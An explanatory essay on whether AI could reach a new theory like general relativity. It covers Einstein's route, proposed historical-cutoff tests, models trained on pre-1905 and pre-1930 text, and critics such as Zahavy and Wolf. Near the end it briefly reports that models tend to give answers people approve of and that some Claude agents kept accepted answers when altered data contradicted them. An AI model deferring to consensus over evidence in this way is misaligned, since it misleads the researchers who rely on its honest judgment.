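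No program can check an empirical hypothesis the way one can check a proof. KIRA6 worked in leukaemia cells, for example, but that didn't settle the hypothesis behind it. Buzzard's first question is also far harder to answer outside mathematics. People can compare a few lines of Lean with Riemann's statement, but whether cells in a dish are a good model of an ageing eye is itself a scientific question.

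Automatic checking also makes bad ideas quick to reject. Nobody had to spend a month in the laboratory testing any of the 650 ideas that failed in August. Success in mathematics should therefore transfer best to work whose answers a computer can verify, such as algorithms, cryptography and some theoretical physics. It is much weaker evidence about fields like medicine.

It is also weak evidence about AI's ability to pose conjectures, because a proof checker can't measure a conjecture's importance. Riemann said little more than that his hypothesis was very probable, and moved on. Mathematicians learned how much it mattered over the following decades, as they proved many theorems that assumed it.

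## Could AI reach a new theory such as relativity?

AI's best results, from the work on stolen phage tails to the work on the Riemann hypothesis, answered questions that people had posed, using existing concepts. General relativity changed the concepts by replacing Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, which explained Mercury's orbit without a hidden planet.

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people had written up to 1911 and testing whether it could reach general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have to derive the theory itself, whereas current models have been trained on many explanations of relativity, so asking them to derive it would mostly test their memory. Philip Ball described the idea and the first related experiments in *Nature*, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*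 (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises his account for Chinese readers.

### Einstein's route

In Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), the speed of light is the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity, and no influence can travel faster. This conflicted with Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly over any distance. The special theory also left out observers who speed up or slow down. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, follows Einstein's work on these problems over the next decade.

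In 1907, while writing a review article, Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Acceleration can also mimic gravity. If a rocket pulls a closed lift through empty space at a steadily increasing speed, objects dropped together inside it hit the floor at the same time, as they do on Earth. A passenger can't tell the two situations apart, and Einstein proposed that, within a small enough space, there is no difference between them, an idea known as the equivalence principle.

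It explained an old coincidence. In Newton's physics an object has a gravitational mass, m(g), which sets how hard gravity pulls it, and an inertial mass, m(i), which sets how hard it is to move. It falls with acceleration

a = (m(g)/m(i)) × g

Here g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the ratio is the same for every substance to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why. In the rocket-drawn lift no explanation is needed, because the floor rushes up to everything at once.

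The principle also led to new predictions. A beam of light takes ten billionths of a second to cross a lift three metres wide. If the lift accelerates as fast as objects fall on Earth, the floor rises about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in that time, roughly a third of the width of a proton. The beam bends down by that much relative to the passenger, so gravity must bend light too. In 1911 Einstein used this reasoning to calculate that the Sun would deflect passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The correct figure is about twice that, because the lift argument leaves out the curvature of space.

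For the rest he needed mathematics he didn't know. From 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces. By 1913 they had nearly the right equation, but they dropped it because a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging fields made it seem to contradict Newton. The theory they published instead was wrong. Among other faults, it moved Mercury's perihelion by an extra 18 arcseconds per century, when astronomers needed 43. In 1915 Einstein returned to the approach he had abandoned, and in November he sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the finished equation:

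R(ik) − ½ g(ik) R = −κ T(ik)

The left side describes how space and time curve, and the right side describes the matter and energy that curve them.

Given this history, 1911 is an odd year to end the training text, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle and its consequence for light in German journals. A model trained on those papers would already have the idea that started the theory and would have to find only the mathematics. To test whether AI could come up with the idea itself, the training text would have to end by about 1906.

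### Rules for a fair test

David Harel of the Weizmann Institute, David Benrimoh of McGill University and three colleagues have proposed a more general version, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough and compile everything people knew before it. The system can train on this collection.
3. The experts tell the system what puzzled scientists at the time, taking care not to highlight the clues that later turned out to matter.
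4. The system can ask for experiments, and the experts give it the results of any that scientists of the period could have done.
5. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

The run ends when the system asserts a wrong answer. Einstein would have failed under this rule, because he asserted a wrong answer in 1913, two years before he reached the right one.

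Formal equivalence is also less clear than it sounds. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz defended the idea of the ether after Michelson and Morley failed to detect it. He proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel, which cancels the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity didn't need the ether. With later corrections by Henri Poincaré, Lorentz's theory made the same predictions as Einstein's, so an examiner who compared only the formulas would pass both, although most physicists now consider Einstein's the breakthrough.

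### Models from 1900 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running Hassabis's test. His project, Machina Mirabilis, includes *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It learned from about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905, which include Lorentz's work but not special relativity. Another model, with a 1900 cutoff, learned from 22 billion tokens.

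Hla gave the 1900 model extra physics texts, then used rewards to train variants such as *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, which is strange if light is a smooth wave. In 1905 Einstein explained it by proposing that light comes in packets of energy.

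According to Zhang Jiaxin, Hla described the photoelectric effect and Einstein's lift thought experiment to the model. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. But it could not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

Even a good answer about the lift would have been weak evidence, since the prompt contained Einstein's own thought experiment. The rewards may also have leaked later physics, because whoever scores an answer about the photoelectric effect has to know what a good one looks like, and that knowledge comes from after 1900.

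Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases dating up to the end of 1930 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). That cutoff is too late to test whether the model could reach relativity, but it could be tested on later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

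So far the team has tried something easier. They showed the model a few short programs in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. It solved a few, and every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, it received a program that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

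Much of the work went into keeping the future out:

- Software filtered out documents that contained anachronistic phrases. Some still got through, because old books have modern introductions and library records give wrong dates. The model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany.
- The best modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, while the older kind makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently as it would from human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to about 70%.
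- The team wrote its first training conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books. Later stages used Claude models to grade answers and hold conversations, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the model.
- They trained a "modern twin", identical in design, on web text. The old model did worse than its twin on standard tests, but about half of its deficit in knowledge disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

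The twin is the most useful of these controls because it helps separate the effect of the old text from the effect of the model's size. A leak matters more in a test of discovery than in a test of general knowledge, because one stray footnote about curved space could give a model the idea it was supposed to find.

### What a failure is worth

The largest training sets in Liu and colleagues' analogy study were more than 50 times the size of talkie's and more than 600 times the size of the Hla 1900 model's. Models trained on as little text as these two may fail to reach relativity because they can't do school physics.

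Some invented numbers show how little such a failure means. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that language models could reach a new theory in principle. If they could, a very small one would still fail 99% of the time. If they couldn't, it would always fail. After a failure, the 50% should fall to

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.7%

If a model as strong as today's best would fail only 60% of the time, its failure would lower the figure to 37.5%. Nobody can run that test, because there isn't enough old text to train such a model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A corpus that ended in 1906 would be smaller.

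Language widens the gap. Both teams used English text, but Einstein worked mainly with German literature. The standard account of the geometry he needed, by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, appeared in French in 1900.

Researchers can also try to avoid contamination by disguising the question they put to a modern model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without any of the field's vocabulary and ask models to work out the solution. This allows researchers to use the strongest models available, but a model trained on many accounts of Einstein's falling lift might still recognise it without the usual terms.

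### Can language models jump?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a larger language model would fail as well. He starts with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In it, a curved line represents the jump from sense experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. Scientists then deduce predictions from the axioms and compare them with experience. Zahavy's argument from this diagram has four premises, and each has a reply.

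The first is that discovery requires the jump. Nobody can deduce axioms, because deduction starts from them, and Zahavy thinks that collecting observations doesn't produce them either. He calls the missing step abduction, but Peirce's schema for abduction takes the new idea as given, so the term names the step without explaining it. The jump may also have been smaller than the word suggests. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton noted that bodies which all accelerate equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if they weren't accelerating. That is a large part of Einstein's thought about the falling man, published 220 years earlier. Newton used it to simplify calculations, whereas Einstein treated it as a fact about the nature of gravity.

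Zahavy also argues that Einstein had very little data. Newton's theory already reproduced nearly all the observations, and astronomers thought an unseen planet, Vulcan, would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. This is a problem for the view, held by some AI researchers, that discovery is a form of compression, in which a scientist looks for the shortest rule that reproduces the observations.

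This premise counts strongly against a network trained only on measurements. It counts less against a language model, which learns from what physicists wrote, including a great deal about the clash between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity. Poincaré proposed in 1905 that gravity travels at the speed of light, and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity before Einstein had finished his. Einstein also had some data. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass had been measured extremely precisely but not explained, and Mercury's orbit helped him reject his theory of 1913. Discover's *Testing the Limit of Einstein's Theories* calls Mercury's orbit the one unequivocal confirmation of general relativity that he lived to see.

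Nordström's case partly supports Zahavy, though. His theory was consistent, agreed with special relativity and was mathematically much simpler than Einstein's. It predicted that Mercury's perihelion would shift in the wrong direction, but astronomers could still explain the mismatch by unseen matter. A system that looked for the simplest repair to Newton's theory might well have settled on Nordström's.

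The third premise is that language models have no way to make the jump. Zahavy grants that they are good at induction (finding patterns in examples) and are rapidly mastering deduction. He even thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could derive general relativity. But Einstein got those assumptions by imagining the physical sensation of falling, and he said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. A language model works with words without having felt what they refer to.

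The concession that AI can do deduction is increasingly well supported. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues made from unpublished calculations, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, for less than $3 each. Another physicist, Andreas Karch, now gives the model one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to correct in nearly all of them. Grossmann made an error of this kind in 1913, and an assistant that caught it might have saved Einstein two years.

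The claim about jumping has less evidence. Zahavy infers it from how models learn and from how Einstein described his own mind, and he reports no experiment that tests it. He also says that ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must guess a hidden rule from a few coloured grids, requires an abductive leap, but OpenAI's o3 had already scored 76% on the original version in December 2024. He answers that ARC lacks the physical side of Einstein's thought experiment. If that is the difference, models lack a body or a simulator, and their general ability to guess an explanation is no longer in dispute. In simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, GPT-5.5 worked out every rule of an invented chemistry.

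In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the network trained on planetary orbits, called the disproof real conceptual progress, according to Zhang Jiaxin. Mullainathan said the model had introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he added that it had combined ideas from the existing literature, and he did not consider the disproof a breakthrough like Einstein's.

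Zahavy's last premise is that world models, which are AI systems that simulate an environment, might supply the jump. In some, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, an agent can act and see what changes. An AI system could use one to simulate cutting the lift's cable and watch what happens.

It isn't clear that Zahavy's proposal would help. A world model learns from recordings of the ordinary world, so a falling lift inside it would behave as lifts ordinarily do. An AI would still have to supply the interpretation that falling and floating are the same state, as Einstein did. Agents can already push and drop whatever they like in simulated laboratories with exact laws, yet the strongest models still tend to miss hidden causes. Zahavy himself notes that mathematics would need some other kind of grounding.

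### Prediction without theory

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) complain instead that the use of AI in physics has been moving away from theory. They think AI is probably creative enough.

In one account of the history of science, people first predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing any laws, then found formulas such as Kepler's, and finally derived the formulas from principles, as Newton and Einstein did. AI has moved in the opposite direction. BACON and its successors looked for formulas, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, make accurate predictions without one. This makes it hard for them to start a revolution, because when they fail, their developers retrain them, whereas scientists with a failed theory can ask which of its assumptions is wrong.

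Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into three kinds:

| Kind of discovery | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Protein folding, weather prediction |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

They admit that the boundaries between the rows are imprecise. The first exact solution of Einstein's equations, which Karl Schwarzschild found within weeks of their publication, belongs in the top row, yet it led to the idea of black holes.

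The backward trend fairly described the most famous systems, and Shalyt and colleagues blame human incentives, since accurate predictions bring quick rewards. But results from the second half of 2026 go against the trend. Raju's test required explicit derivations. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. After they fixed the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. Systems like these reason with theories, in steps that people can read.

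None of this fills the empty cell in the table. Raju says that his benchmark has reached the limit of well-defined calculations, and that what remains is open research, which can't serve as an exam. Shalyt and colleagues also think the hard part is choosing which idea to pursue. They write that "novelty is cheap" and that the great physicists had a feeling for which strange idea would be worth years of effort. People rarely write that feeling down, so models have little to learn it from.

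They also think that models give up odd ideas too easily, because training pulls them towards the consensus. The agent that gave up early on one of the NeurIPS questions fits this view. Einstein, by contrast, went back to an idea two years after dropping it. But persistence may be easier to add than taste. Gusev and Bernal Neira told their agents not to stop, and the agents worked for weeks.

As a remedy, Shalyt and colleagues propose a workshop for theories, in which an AI system would adopt temporary axioms, use algebra software to work out their consequences, and change the axioms when those consequences contradicted one another or the data. Physicists already have some of the software. The researchers acknowledge that even this might not produce a new theory like relativity, because simple theories that anyone can test may have become scarce. To find out, they suggest testing AI both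 on invented worlds and on real knowledge up to a historical cutoff. If AI succeeded in those tests but still found nothing new about the real world, the cause would probably be a scarcity of such theories in physics.

### New science, new words

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has spent decades observing physicists, thinks the obstacle is social. He argues that new science needs new language, which people make by talking and working together. A model trained on text gets the words after a community has settled what they mean. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and the successful ones had been in touch with people who had already built one.

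The history of general relativity partly supports him. In 1916, Schwarzschild's solution described what we now call a black hole, but physicists argued for about forty years over what happens at its edge, and the name caught on only in the late 1960s. But Einstein assembled the theory largely from existing terms. Riemann's curvature dates from the nineteenth century, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one "world" in 1908.

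AI agents can now form communities of a sort. The society of 936 agents had the setting Collins describes, except for bodies and a shared laboratory. Yet in their most popular subject, the agents introduced new methods and concepts much less often than accepted human papers did. This fits his claim, although the comparison was biased towards the human papers. Shalyt and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments in which cooperating agents drifted from ordinary language into codes of their own. A private code isn't a scientific concept until others find it useful, but these experiments suggest that AI can make language too.

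AI may not need a community of its own. People soon simplified Claude's 3SUM proof and proposed new conjectures to replace the old hypotheses. If Claude had produced a new concept, the same people could have taken it up. Collins's argument would then apply only to AI working alone, and AI could still start a theory that people develop.

### Trained to agree

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, that current methods would produce "yes-men on servers". He writes that he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, because schools reward known answers while research requires questions that nobody has thought or dared to ask. He sees models as perfect students, because they learn to predict what people usually write and then to give answers that people approve of, and the standard tests consist of questions with known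 answers. He would prefer to test whether a model can challenge its own training text.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports his view. For example, models tended not to propose null hypotheses, and Claude agents kept accepted answers when altered gene data contradicted them.

But models also contradict experts. The 3SUM algorithm, for instance, undermined an assumption that nobody had asked the model to question. In Raju's test, GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have missed about a tenth of the problems. When he and his colleagues gave it the human solutions and asked it to find its mistakes, it correctly replied that most of the mistakes were in the human solutions, including one by Karch.

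In both of these cases, a proof or a calculation could show who was right. In 1907, nobody could have used either one to check Einstein's claim that gravity and acceleration are the same, and he needed eight more years to turn it into a theory that Mercury's orbit could confirm.
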